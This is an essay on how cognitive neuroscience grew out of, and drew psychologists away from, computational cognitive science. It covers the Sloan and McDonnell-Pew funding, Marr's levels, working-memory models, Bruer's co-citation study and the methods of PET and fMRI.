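# How cognitive neuroscience drew psychologists away from computational cognitive science

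## What cognitive science was before brain imaging

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. It rests on the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. The field took shape in the 1950s, mostly in the United States, and gained a journal, a society and backing from a foundation in the late 1970s. Cognitive neuroscience is younger. Its researchers study how the brain produces thought and behaviour, using brain imaging, recordings from neurons, studies of patients with brain damage and models of neural circuits. From the late 1980s many psychologists moved towards it.

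Around 2010 the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini began to argue that cognitive neuroscience was replacing cognitive science "as it was originally conceived", which meant chiefly an alliance between cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, with other disciplines in supporting roles. The first evidence was informal. Nearly all the keynote speakers at an international conference on cognitive science had relied on neural data, and two psychologists there agreed that many colleagues would now hesitate to call themselves cognitive scientists. Boone and Piccinini (2015) made the argument at length in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* and added that the change was warranted. By 2025 Piccinini had stopped using the label "cognitive science", partly because almost no university has a department of that name. The lack of departments is weak evidence of replacement, since the field never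 had many. The case also interests people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend and value), because their field depends on a better-funded one, research on making AI more capable.

### Six disciplines and one premise

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists, who studied stimuli and responses and avoided discussing what happened in between. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) dated the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a "logic machine", a computer program for proving theorems. Noam Chomsky treated grammar as a system of formal rules, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. A group from IBM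 also presented work on the brain, having used the largest computer then available to test Donald Hebb's theory of how neurons form working groups.

The six-discipline alliance came out of a negotiation over money. In 1976 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience and wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. The next year, Miller learned that a staff member was thinking of recommending that it fund only artificial intelligence. He objected that the money would be spent on computers, and argued that at least six disciplines had a stake. He regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology as peripheral.

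The foundation agreed and assembled a committee, which met once, in Kansas City. Its members soon declined to judge any field but their own, so each summarized one discipline, and three editors, including Miller, pieced the summaries together. The resulting 1978 report had a single figure, a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines between corners, connecting the disciplines where they thought joint work was already well defined, such as psycholinguistics between psychology and linguistics.

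The disciplines in the hexagon shared a common objective, which was "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain embodies them (the report, quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*). A representation here is something inside the system that stands for something else, as a numeral stands for a number. A computation is a rule-governed change from one representation to another. *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) shortens the field's premise to "cognition is computation".

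Scholars disagree about how much unity the founders of cognitive science wanted, and the answer affects what the field can be said to have lost. Núñez and colleagues argue that the founders meant to build one cohesive science with integrated theories, and that it never arrived. Gentner asked two of the founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins. Norman had never expected a single coherent view of cognition. Collins had not thought about the matter and had simply wanted a journal where psychologists, linguists and AI researchers could compare theories. Rosenbloom points to two versions of the ambition in the older literature, a strong one in which the borders between disciplines dissolve and a weak one in which the disciplines cooperate. The weak version is the fairer baseline, because a failure to merge the six disciplines would not show that another field had taken them over.

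The alliance was initially open to neuroscience. One of the smaller Sloan grants went to Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell Medical School, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience, well before the McDonnell-Pew grants gave that field its own funding.

### Why psychologists could leave the brain aside

Although neuroscience had a corner of the hexagon, many psychologists felt free to ignore it, partly because of a philosophical doctrine called functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the thing that has the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry uses pain as its example. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is hurt, the wish for relief, and crying out. To a functionalist, any internal state with those causes and effects counts as pain. In 1967 the philosopher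 Hilary Putnam pointed out that octopuses and mammals both seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, and concluded that pain is very unlikely to be one particular kind of brain state.

Computers made the idea concrete, because the same program can run on different hardware. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes two versions of an AND gate, a device whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. In one version, two closed switches complete a circuit and power an electromagnet, which closes a third switch. In the other, a leashed cat strains hard enough to lift a gate only when it sees two mice at once, and the open gate lets a third mouse reach some cheese. Both devices compute the same function. On this view, a cognitive scientist has to describe what an AND gate does and how such gates combine into a program, while electronics or physiology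 explains how each gate works.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also made a positive argument for staying at the level of the program. He imagined a pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict the next digit. A description in terms of neurons and muscle contractions would cover only one way of learning the number, noticing the crash and moving the finger, so it would miss the generalisation that covers every such caller.

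According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a core motive for these arguments was to keep cognitive psychology independent, and the strongest versions implied that the field neither could nor should look to neuroscience for guidance.

That conclusion goes further than the premises. Even if pain or memory could exist in silicon, in people it is still something the brain does, and a psychologist who wants to know which program people run might learn a good deal from studying the brain. Block concedes that anyone trying to work out the program of a computer of alien design would be a fool not to open it up. Boone and Piccinini point out that functionalism justifies neglecting the brain only if one also assumes that the brain resembles a general-purpose digital computer, which uses the same hardware for every program. Looking inside such a machine reveals little about the particular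 program it is running. If the brain instead has circuits specialised for particular tasks, its structure reveals more about the computation.

Most students still learn the division of labour as David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, formulated it. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that studying perception through neurons alone was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only to a researcher who already understands aerodynamics.

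Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Together these four conditions define addition, so the theory explains why the machine does not, say, multiply the prices.

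The second level consists of a representation and an algorithm. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum passes nine. With binary digits, it would need different steps to reach the same total. The third level is the physical device, which may be gears, transistors or a child doing sums on paper.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Six years earlier, the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had listed four levels and called them "nearly independent". Both versions assigned different kinds of evidence to different kinds of question. Anatomy and recordings from neurons bear mainly on the hardware. Recordings can also offer hints about representations, but Marr urged extreme caution in drawing such inferences before one knows what needs computing. Behaviour gives more direct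 evidence about algorithms, because different algorithms break down in different ways under strain. Marr's work with Tomaso Poggio on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the two eyes' images, is an example. Mainly because of perceptual experiments, they gave up their first algorithm as an account of the brain's method and found support for a second, but their theory of the computation stayed the same.

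Marr wanted to link all three levels, including the brain's hardware. But a psychologist could study the top two and leave the third to others, and according to Boone and Piccinini, many did. They add that working scientists were less explicit about this than the philosophers who spoke for them. Pillow (2024) objects to treating the levels as only loosely connected, because researchers may often understand a biological algorithm more easily by examining the hardware that carries it out.

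### A model that needed no neurons

From the 1950s, psychologists built information-processing models, theories that divide a mental task into stages and memory stores and are usually drawn as boxes and arrows. In *History and core themes*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel give much of the credit for this style to the British psychologist Donald Broadbent. His flow chart of attention showed information passing from sensory channels through memory buffers and a filter into a single channel of limited capacity.

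By the late 1960s, many psychologists thought of short-term memory as one such limited store, which also served as the workspace for reasoning. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch tested this idea in their 1974 chapter *Working Memory*. If remembering and reasoning shared one small store, filling it with digits should severely disrupt reasoning. They asked people to hold a string of digits in mind while judging whether a sentence such as "A follows B" correctly described a pair of letters. With a heavy load of digits, people became slower but still got most of the answers right, which was hard to explain if both tasks relied on a single store.

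Baddeley and Hitch therefore divided the store. In the familiar form of their model, a central executive directs attention and assigns work to two subsystems. The phonological loop holds speech sounds, which fade within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations.

The loop yields a prediction that anyone can check with a list of words and a stopwatch. If a sound lasts *t* seconds without refreshing, and a person can say *r* words per second, the loop can keep about

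*n* = *r* × *t*

words alive, because the speaker has to get back to the first word before it fades. Take *t* as two seconds. Someone who says three short words a second should remember about six of them; with longer words, at one and a half a second, about three. So people should recall lists of short words better than lists of long ones. The advantage should also disappear for written words if people have to repeat something irrelevant aloud while reading, since that occupies the inner voice. Baddeley, Neil Thomson and Mary Buchanan reported both results in 1975. Other psychologists have since questioned whether speaking time is what makes long words harder, and they have done it with better-matched lists of words.

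In Marr's terms, the loop belongs to the middle level because it consists of a representation (speech sounds) and a process that works on it (rehearsal). The same results would confirm or refute the prediction wherever in the brain the loop was located. Baddeley and Hitch did draw on patients with brain damage, but they used the patients' pattern of scores on memory tests.

### Four tests of absorption

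Piccinini's word "replaced" covers several changes that can happen separately. Absorption means that a better-resourced field takes over another field's people, money, methods and questions. It is easier to check than replacement because each of these leaves a different kind of record.

| Test | Evidence for absorption | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People | Cognitive psychologists retrain in brain imaging, and departments fill vacant psychology posts with neuroscientists | Cognitive neuroscience recruits mostly from biology and medicine, and the number of psychologists doing behavioural or modelling work holds steady |
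| Money | Grants for basic behavioural research shrink as neural grants grow, or funders make a brain measure a condition of support | Neural grants come on top of a stable or growing behavioural budget |
| Methods | Studies that use behaviour or computational models alone become scarce in the journals that once printed them | Brain measures appear beside experiments and models without displacing them |
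| Questions | Researchers ask where in the brain a process happens and stop asking what its steps are | Researchers use brain data to choose between rival accounts of the steps |

Núñez and colleagues also used four indicators, two from publications and two from institutions, but to test whether cognitive science had become one integrated field. A negative result would not show that another field had absorbed it.

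The changing mix of disciplines in the journal *Cognitive Science* does not show that researchers moved into neuroscience. In the journal's first two issues in each decade, Gentner found that psychologists' share rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008, which she calls a takeover by psychology. The share of submissions from AI and computer science has meanwhile fallen steeply. One reason she offers is that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that do not require them to think about cognition.

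A field's share of funding can fall even as its funding grows. If behavioural and neural research each received $100 million, and some years later received $110 million and $300 million respectively, the behavioural share would have dropped from half to just over a quarter, yet behavioural researchers as a group would have more to spend than before. The larger neural budget may still attract them, and some may move into neural research, but showing that would require evidence about the researchers themselves.

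Psychology and neuroscience can each adopt the other's methods. Boone and Piccinini say that one mark of cognitive neuroscience is the use of cognitive psychologists' experimental procedures in neuroscience experiments. Counting brain scans would make such a study look like a gain for neuroscience alone.

Applying the questions test requires reading the studies, because budgets and staff lists don't show what researchers are trying to find out. In 1974, Baddeley and Hitch wanted to know how many memory stores there are, what each one holds and why it loses information. Suppose one team scans people rehearsing digits and reports which brain regions became active. Another scans people remembering words and then locations, to find out whether the two depend on separate stores. Only the second team is still working on Baddeley and Hitch's question, even though both have the same scanner, the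 same kind of grant and the same job titles.

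## How two foundations helped create cognitive neuroscience

Cognitive neuroscience had a name about ten years before it had its own foundation programme. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *About CNS*, Michael Gazzaniga and George Miller came up with the name in a New York taxi in the late 1970s. They were on their way to a dinner for scientists from Rockefeller and Cornell universities who planned to study how the brain gives rise to the mind and needed a name for the subject. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Interview with a Brain Science Mastermind*, the interviewer put the date at 1980. Either way, the Sloan Foundation was building up cognitive science at the time.

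In the *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga recalled that neuroscience and cognitive science needed each other in the mid-1970s because neuroscience often had no theory and cognitive science had no real constraints. A psychologist's model might reproduce what people did, but nobody could tell whether the brain did it the same way. The plan was to build a cognitive model first and then look for the neural components that matched it. Psychologists would continue to supply the theories, and brain research would help to choose among them. Stephen Kosslyn, who was developing a model of mental imagery, was one of the first to try this approach.

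### A book of forced conversations

Little of this had happened by the mid-1980s. In *Mind and brain*, LeDoux and Hirst (1986) complained that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists ought to be natural allies but mostly worked in isolation. Joseph LeDoux was a neuroscientist whom Gazzaniga had mentored, and William Hirst was a psychologist. They said they meant to force the two groups to address each other. For each of four topics (attention, perception, memory and emotion), a neuroscientist and a psychologist wrote separate reviews and then commented on each other's.

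The chapters on attention show how far apart the groups were. Hirst wrote the psychological review, and David Lee Robinson and Steven Petersen, who recorded from single neurons in monkeys at the US National Eye Institute, wrote the neurobiological one. In *Can We Talk?*, Bruer (2009) compared the references in the two reviews. Hirst cited 93 authors and Robinson and Petersen cited 135, but the reviews had only four authors and three papers in common. Only the cognitive psychologist Michael Posner was a major figure in both.

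Three years later, MIT Press and the Cognitive Neuroscience Institute, which Gazzaniga had founded, published the first issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, dated winter 1989. Gazzaniga was its first editor. He moved the methods section to the end of each article because he wanted people to read the journal, and to read it for the question and the answer. Many researchers disliked this, and the methods eventually went back to their usual place.

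### Twelve million dollars

The aerospace magnate James McDonnell started the James S. McDonnell Foundation of St. Louis in 1950 with $500,000, and for about thirty years it gave mainly to schools, hospitals and charities in its home city. By the late 1980s its managers were spending much more on research and, according to The Scientist's *McDonnell Out Shopping for Neuroscience Bargains*, wanted each dollar to have the greatest possible effect. A young field with few other patrons suited that aim. They joined the Pew Charitable Trusts of Philadelphia in a $12 million programme, the McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience.

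The foundations first planned to give six institutions $1.2 million each over three years. More than a dozen universities competed, and Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* named thirteen bids. In December 1989 the foundations made eight awards. One went to a joint centre in La Jolla, California, run by the University of California, San Diego, the Scripps Clinic and the Salk Institute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*, the other seven went to the University of Arizona, Dartmouth College, Johns Hopkins University, the Montreal Neurological Institute, the University of Oregon, Oxford University and MIT. Brown, Harvard, Iowa, Pittsburgh and Yale bid unsuccessfully.

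Eight grants of $1.2 million would come to $9.6 million, or four-fifths of the programme. James S. McDonnell Foundation records list $1.2 million for both San Diego and Oxford, though they put the San Diego grant at four years rather than the newspaper's three. Over three years, that would be $400,000 a year for each centre. The La Jolla grant was to support eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows. The centre's director, Terrence Sejnowski, ran the Salk Institute's laboratory for computational neurobiology, so at least one of the founding centres was led by a modeller.

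The foundations also gave smaller awards to individuals, and Dupont described two kinds in *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience*. Postdoctoral researchers could apply for a non-renewable award of $30,000 a year for two years. The foundations preferred projects that needed at least two subfields to work together, and they particularly wanted to support good work that other funders were unlikely to pay for. Scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in a field other than their own could apply for a one-year grant.

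Under these terms, the training grants paid researchers to change fields, and a psychologist with a neurologist as a partner had a stronger application than one who proposed only behavioural experiments. But a physiologist who wanted to learn how to design a memory experiment was just as eligible. The sums were also modest. If the centres took $9.6 million, the remaining $2.4 million would have paid for at most forty of the two-year awards.

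Some centres continued after their first grants ended. The James S. McDonnell Foundation renewed its funding for the centre at McGill University, home of the Montreal Neurological Institute, with $528,000 under Brenda Milner and Michael Petrides. Gazzaniga left Dartmouth, which had received the first centre grant, for the University of California, Davis, and started a centre there. In 1993 the foundation gave Davis $480,000 for one more year.

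Gazzaniga and his Davis colleague Ron Mangun then helped set up the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. It first met in San Francisco on 27–29 March, with 400 people registered, according to UC Davis' undated announcement, *Meeting of the Minds on Brains to Take Place in San Francisco*. The year was almost certainly 1994, because the society's *CNS 2023* (2023) described the 2023 annual meeting as the thirtieth. Mangun said the field needed a society because psychologists and neuroscientists still did not regularly go to each other's meetings. LeDoux and Hirst had made much the same complaint eight years earlier.

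Students learned the new field partly at summer institutes. The James S. McDonnell Foundation gave Dartmouth, where Gazzaniga was working again, $252,091 for the 1999, 2000 and 2001 institutes. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the government's National Institute of Mental Health also funded the institute between 1997 and 2007, providing $121,429 in the 2005 fiscal year.

Gazzaniga had a leading part in the journal, the society, the centres and the summer institutes, so they are not four separate signs that scientists were demanding a new field. When the society first met, he was also directing the McDonnell-Pew programme. The 400 registrations are better evidence of demand, because those people decided for themselves to come.

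### How the Sloan Foundation had spent its money

McDonnell-Pew began at $4 million a year, which matched or exceeded the average annual spending of the Sloan Foundation's cognitive science programme a decade earlier. Gardner (1987), in *Las primeras décadas de la ciencia cognitiva*, a chapter from the Spanish edition of his Sloan-supported history of the field, reported that Sloan first set aside up to $15 million for five to seven years and later raised the total to $20 million. That averages about $2.9 million to $4 million a year.

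Adjusted for inflation, the McDonnell-Pew programme was no larger in its first three years than Sloan's had been, and was probably smaller. American consumer prices rose by about half between 1980 and 1989, so Sloan's $20 million was worth about $30 million in 1989 money, or $4.3 million to $6 million a year. If psychologists moved because neuroscience had more money, the extra money must have come from somewhere other than the first McDonnell-Pew grants.

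The programs had similar designs. Sloan began with small grants to many institutions, then gave large grants to a few universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. McDonnell and Pew also concentrated their money on a few places and rewarded work across disciplines. But Sloan was trying to get six disciplines to talk to one another, and Gardner describes quarrels at every stage over what the field was and who understood it properly. Researchers objected so strongly to the 1978 state-of-the-art report that it never appeared in print. Gardner thought each reader had judged it from the standpoint of his own discipline and found his own work undervalued. McDonnell and Pew had an easier job because they wanted to join the study of the mind to the study of the brain, and could leave out anthropology and most of philosophy.

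Miller regretted that the Sloan Foundation had not followed up its initiative, although the seminars and contacts of the early 1980s had a lasting influence. By 1990 the Sloan programme had ended, and a young psychologist who wanted foundation money for work across disciplines could apply to a new programme on the brain. Over the following decade the McDonnell Foundation renewed some of its centre grants, and a federal agency helped pay for the training. This continuity may have mattered more to careers than the size of the initial grants, because students entering a field need it to last beyond their fellowships.

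### Who cited the two fields together

John Bruer set out to measure when the two fields came together. He used co-citation, which occurs when a later paper cites two authors, whether or not they ever worked together. A rising count suggests that researchers see the two authors' work as related. A new field has no textbooks to identify its leading names, so Bruer took his from the two attention chapters in LeDoux and Hirst's book. He kept everyone whom either chapter cited at least five times, which gave him 28 people, 12 from the psychological side and 16 from the neurobiological side. He then counted how often papers published in 1985, 1988, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005 cited both people in each pair.

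With 28 authors there are 378 possible pairs, too many to read in a diagram. Bruer therefore reduced each year's counts to a Pathfinder network. The method starts with 28 unconnected names and adds links in order, starting with the most frequently co-cited pair. It leaves out a link if the two authors are already connected by a route on which every link is stronger. If papers cite A and B together 50 times, B and C 30 times, and A and C 12 times, the network keeps A–B and B–C but drops A–C, because both links on the route through B are stronger.

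Bruer used the order in which links formed to judge whether psychologists and brain scientists were still separate communities or were forming a joint field. He called a link primary if it brought in an author who had no links yet, and secondary if it joined two existing groups. Separate communities should each form their own group, connected only by a weak secondary link. If a joint field was emerging, primary links between a psychologist and a brain scientist should appear early.

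In 1985, ten psychologists formed one group and ten brain scientists another. The link between them was 10 co-citations of Posner with the neurophysiologist Robert Wurtz. Researchers who record electrical signals from the scalp entered the network after that link, at a strength of 3. By 1988 the links between groups had grown only slightly, to 12 or 13 co-citations. Posner and Petersen now had a primary link, but it was among the last to enter the network.

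Two years later it was the second to enter:

| Year | Co-citations of Posner and Petersen | Share of all co-citations among the 28 | Place in the order of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 | 0.8% | 21st |
| 1990 | 56 | 2.6% | 2nd |
| 1995 | 197 | 7.2% | 1st |
| 2000 | 336 | 9.0% | 1st |

A link between Posner and Kenneth Heilman, who studied patients with brain damage, also rose from nineteenth to sixth. Together these links produced the first mixed group in 1990, made up of eight cognitive psychologists, two neuropsychologists and Petersen. Bruer called it a cognitive neuroscience cluster. The scalp-recording researchers had joined it by 2000. Most of the neurophysiologists who recorded from single cells never did and were still a separate group in 2005.

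Between 1985 and 2005, all co-citations among the 28 authors grew 2.6-fold, while those pairing a psychologist with a brain scientist grew about 11-fold and reached 40 per cent of the total. These figures imply that such co-citations made up a little under a tenth of the total in 1985. They also spread across more pairs of authors. Only a quarter of the possible pairs of a psychologist and a brain scientist had any co-citations in 1985, but 62 per cent did by 1995.

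One partnership accounts for a good deal of this. In 1985 Petersen had moved from Wurtz's laboratory to Washington University in St. Louis, where he joined Posner and others who were using PET, a way of mapping blood flow in the brain. Posner and Petersen were the only psychologist and neuroscientist among the 28 who published together. Their 1990 review of the brain's attention system had more than 2,100 citations by late 2008. A paper that cites their joint work can raise the co-citation count without bringing together two separate lines of research. In 2005 the pair supplied 10.1 per cent of all co-citations, and about a quarter of those between psychologists and brain scientists. Without the pair, co-citations between the two groups still grew roughly eightfold.

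Bruer's choice of authors is a more serious limit. He covered only attention, which may have been an unusually favourable area because Posner was already known on both sides. Research on reasoning or language might look quite different. His list also stops in 1986, so it leaves out everyone who entered the field later, including students trained by the new programmes. Bruer tested his list against wider samples. He found 173 authors publishing on attention in 1985, but psychologists dominated the subject so heavily that he would have had to include the most prolific half to reach a single neurophysiologist. His selection therefore gave neurophysiologists far more weight in 1985 than their share of publications would have done. In a similar sample of 764 authors for 1990, the top tenth included 11 of his 28, and those 11 were among the most central people in the network. This makes his selection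 more credible for the later years.

Bruer also had a stake in the answer. He was president of the McDonnell Foundation and, according to The Scientist's *John T. Bruer*, oversaw more than $11 million a year in awards, some for cognitive neuroscience. A study showing that the field had flourished reflected well on his foundation. Other researchers can repeat the counts from the same citation indexes, so the figures are less worrying than his choice of topic and the name he gave the cluster. "Cognitive neuroscience" is a generous label for a group in which eight of the eleven members were cognitive psychologists.

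Co-citations also don't show that anyone changed jobs or methods. A psychologist who ran the same behavioural experiments for twenty years could end up in the cluster just because brain-imaging researchers had begun to cite her. On the tests of absorption set out earlier, Bruer's results are mainly evidence about whose work readers connected. They provide little evidence about people or money, and they don't show whether brain scientists had taken over the psychologists' questions or had started helping to answer them. Posner, Petersen and colleagues wrote in 1988 that the "human brain localizes mental operations of the kind posited by cognitive theories," which fits the second possibility.

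Bruer found the mixed cluster in papers published in 1990. Researchers had not yet begun to use fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to map people's thinking, and the Decade of the Brain, the federal government's name for the 1990s, had only just begun. The McDonnell-Pew centres had won their grants in December 1989, and most papers published in 1990 would have been written before the centres had spent much of the money. So the programme cannot have started the convergence, although it may well have helped to turn a citation trend into a career that students could follow.

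The foundation may also have influenced the field earlier, in another way. In 1980 it gave Washington University $5.5 million for a Center for the Study of Higher Brain Function, according to WashU Outlook's *Empowering a community*. Five years later Petersen arrived there to work with Posner on PET. The foundation was already spending heavily on brain research at the university where the field's most important partnership formed, though the gift does not prove that the foundation paid for Petersen and Posner's scans.

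## What a brain-imaging study requires

Michael Posner was in St. Louis partly because James McDonnell, who was funding a brain research centre at Washington University, wanted it to hire a psychologist to direct the behavioural work. The neurologist Marcus Raichle described the arrangement in his memoir for the Society for Neuroscience, *Marcus E. Raichle, Sr*. Raichle's laboratory already had a scanner and the engineers and chemists to run it, but it needed a principled way to design the tasks that people did inside the scanner.

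Posner brought a way of comparing tasks from cognitive psychology. He published a study of single words with Steven Petersen, Raichle and two colleagues in 1988. Smith and Jonides (1997) reported that researchers using PET typically compared tasks in the way Posner's group had pioneered.

### Taking one task away from another

Positron emission tomography (PET) depends on a radioactive tracer. In St. Louis, the team injected water made with a short-lived radioactive form of oxygen into a vein. Busy parts of the brain receive more blood and therefore more of the tracer. When an oxygen atom decays, it releases a particle that collides with an electron, and the collision sends two photons in opposite directions. If two detectors on opposite sides of the head register photons at almost the same moment, the decay happened somewhere on the line between them. A computer combines many of these lines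 into a map of blood flow.

Each scan took less than a minute. Half of the radioactive oxygen decays every two minutes, so the team could scan again after ten minutes, up to twelve times in a session. An older PET method, which tracked glucose, took 40 minutes for one measurement and required a wait of hours before the next.

Researchers can learn little about thinking from a single map of blood flow, because the whole brain needs blood all the time. The team therefore used a series of tasks, each adding something to the previous one, and subtracted each task's map from the next task's map.

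| What the person did | What the team subtracted | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at or listened to nouns | Looking at a fixation point on a blank screen | Seeing or hearing words |
| Said each noun aloud | Looking at or listening to nouns | Speaking |
| Said a verb that suited the noun, such as "hit" for "hammer" | Saying the noun aloud | Working with meaning |

Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond report in *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory* that the last subtraction left three main areas of extra activity. These were in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, the cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface, and the right side of the cerebellum. The cerebellum was a surprise, since neurologists knew it mainly for controlling movement. Reading a word aloud activated a different part of it, so speech movements could not easily explain the result.

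Petersen, Posner and their colleagues concluded that the brain has several parallel routes between the areas that handle the sight, sound, pronunciation and meaning of words. Psychologists had long used reaction times and the errors of patients with brain damage to argue about such routes. This early and influential study therefore counts against absorption on the questions test, because the team used a scanner to study a question psychologists were already debating.

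### What the subtraction assumes

The method is older than brain imaging. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) traces it to the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders, who compared simple reactions with reactions that required a choice. If pressing a button when any light comes on takes 200 milliseconds, and pressing the correct one of two buttons takes 280, the choice should account for the extra 80.

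That arithmetic works only if adding a choice leaves everything else unchanged. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. In the word study, it means people see and pronounce words the same way whether they are repeating a word or searching for a verb. Otherwise, the subtraction captures changes in the old steps along with the new one.

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) describes a test of pure insertion that uses a factorial design, in which an experiment includes every combination of two mental steps. The experiment concerned recognising objects and retrieving their names. Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose the response of one brain area, in arbitrary units, is:

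| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| **No object recognised** | 10 | 10 |
| **Object recognised** | 12 | 18 |

A researcher who tested only the conditions in the bottom row would subtract 12 from 18 and conclude that the area retrieves names, while one who tested only those in the top row would find no difference and conclude that it has nothing to do with names. Both would miss the interaction, because retrieving a name affects this area only when there is an object to recognise. The real experiment produced this pattern in the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, so the assumption of pure insertion failed there. Factorial designs can detect such failures, but even the simplest needs four conditions, twice as many as a subtraction.

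Generating a verb also takes longer than reading a noun, so the frontal activity might have reflected effort rather than meaning. Gabrieli and colleagues describe a later experiment that separated the two with a better control task, a remedy a behavioural psychologist would have recognised. In one condition, people judged whether words were abstract or concrete, which requires meaning. In another condition, they judged whether a word's first and last letters were in alphabetical order, which doesn't require meaning but takes even longer. The left frontal area was more active during the judgement about meaning, even though that judgement was easier.

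Another difficulty is that practice can change the brain activity a task produces. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues returned to the verb task and had people practise on the same nouns. In less than 15 minutes, the pattern of activity became indistinguishable from that of simply repeating words. A new list of nouns brought the original pattern back. The instructions had not changed, but with practice people had probably stopped searching for verbs and begun remembering them. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to the mental steps people are taking, and researchers need to watch behaviour closely even when they are studying brain activity.

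### From blood to a statistical map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, removed the need for a radioactive tracer. It relies on an unexpected finding, published by Raichle and Peter Fox in 1986, that when part of the brain becomes more active, its blood flow rises much more than its oxygen use. The extra blood leaves the area with less deoxygenated haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier after it has given up its oxygen. This form of haemoglobin is weakly magnetic and dims the scanner's signal, so having less of it makes the signal from an active area slightly stronger.

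Seiji Ogawa at Bell Laboratories tested the magnetic part of this idea on rodents. The veins in their brains showed up as dark lines, which disappeared as he gave the animals more oxygen. In 1991 Jack Belliveau and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published human brain maps made with MRI, but they had to inject a contrast agent, so they couldn't repeat the scans quickly. In 1992 four groups, including Ogawa's, published human studies that used the blood's own oxygen signal and needed no injection.

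The fMRI signal usually peaks about five or six seconds after a brief burst of neural activity and takes another ten or so to settle. Someone silently rehearsing short words can get through all six that Baddeley's loop holds before the blood response to the first one peaks. A scanner may record the whole brain every two seconds, dividing it into cubes called voxels that are often two or three millimetres across. A three-millimetre cube of cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI is better evidence about where mental steps happen than timing people's responses, but worse evidence about the order and speed of those steps.

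Researchers deal with the delay by predicting it. Suppose a person alternates between reading nouns and generating verbs. The analyst works out the blood response that each task should produce over time and fits an equation to the signal from each voxel:

*y*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *x*₁(*t*) + *b*₂ × *x*₂(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the voxel's signal at time *t*, *x*₁ is the predicted response to reading, *x*₂ is the predicted response to generating verbs, *b*₀ is the baseline, and *e*(*t*) is the remaining error. The computer chooses the values of *b* that bring the equation closest to the data. The analyst then divides *b*₂ − *b*₁ by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If the difference is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.1, the result is 5, which would be strong evidence in a single planned test.

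According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, linear models of this kind replaced cognitive subtraction because they offered a valid way to judge how certain a result was. The psychological reasoning changed less, since *b*₂ − *b*₁ is still one task minus another. An analyst can add a term for the interaction between two mental steps, or take *x* from a computational model of the person's choices. But the equation cannot correct for a poor control task. It also describes only how activity varies with the task. Inferring a mental process from the active area is a further, riskier step called reverse inference.

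### A hundred discoveries in an empty scan

A psychologist who compares people's memory for short and long words can run one statistical test. An imaging researcher may run 100,000, one for each voxel. Suppose the two tasks have exactly the same effect on the brain, the tests are independent, and the researcher accepts any result that chance would produce only once in a thousand times:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

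The finished picture will show about 100 active voxels, all of them false positives. If voxels were independent, the chance of getting none would be roughly 1 in 10⁴³. In practice they aren't, because neighbouring voxels share blood vessels and the software usually blurs the image. This doesn't lower the expected number of false positives, but it makes them clump together, and a clump looks more like a genuine brain area than scattered dots do.

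The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive among 100,000 voxels below 5 per cent, each voxel has to pass a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0000005. Many real but modest effects fail it. Raichle's group spoke of being "Bonferroni'd to death" and looked for a less severe method, because in the 1980s they often did not know where to expect a response. Statisticians have since developed methods that take the overlap between voxels into account.

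Between 25 and 40 per cent of published fMRI studies had no correction for multiple tests before critics drew attention to the problem in 2010, according to the reference article *Functional magnetic resonance imaging*. By 2012 the figure was 10 per cent. Readers of the earlier studies therefore had good reason to consult a statistician before trusting a brain image.

### What a psychologist had to acquire

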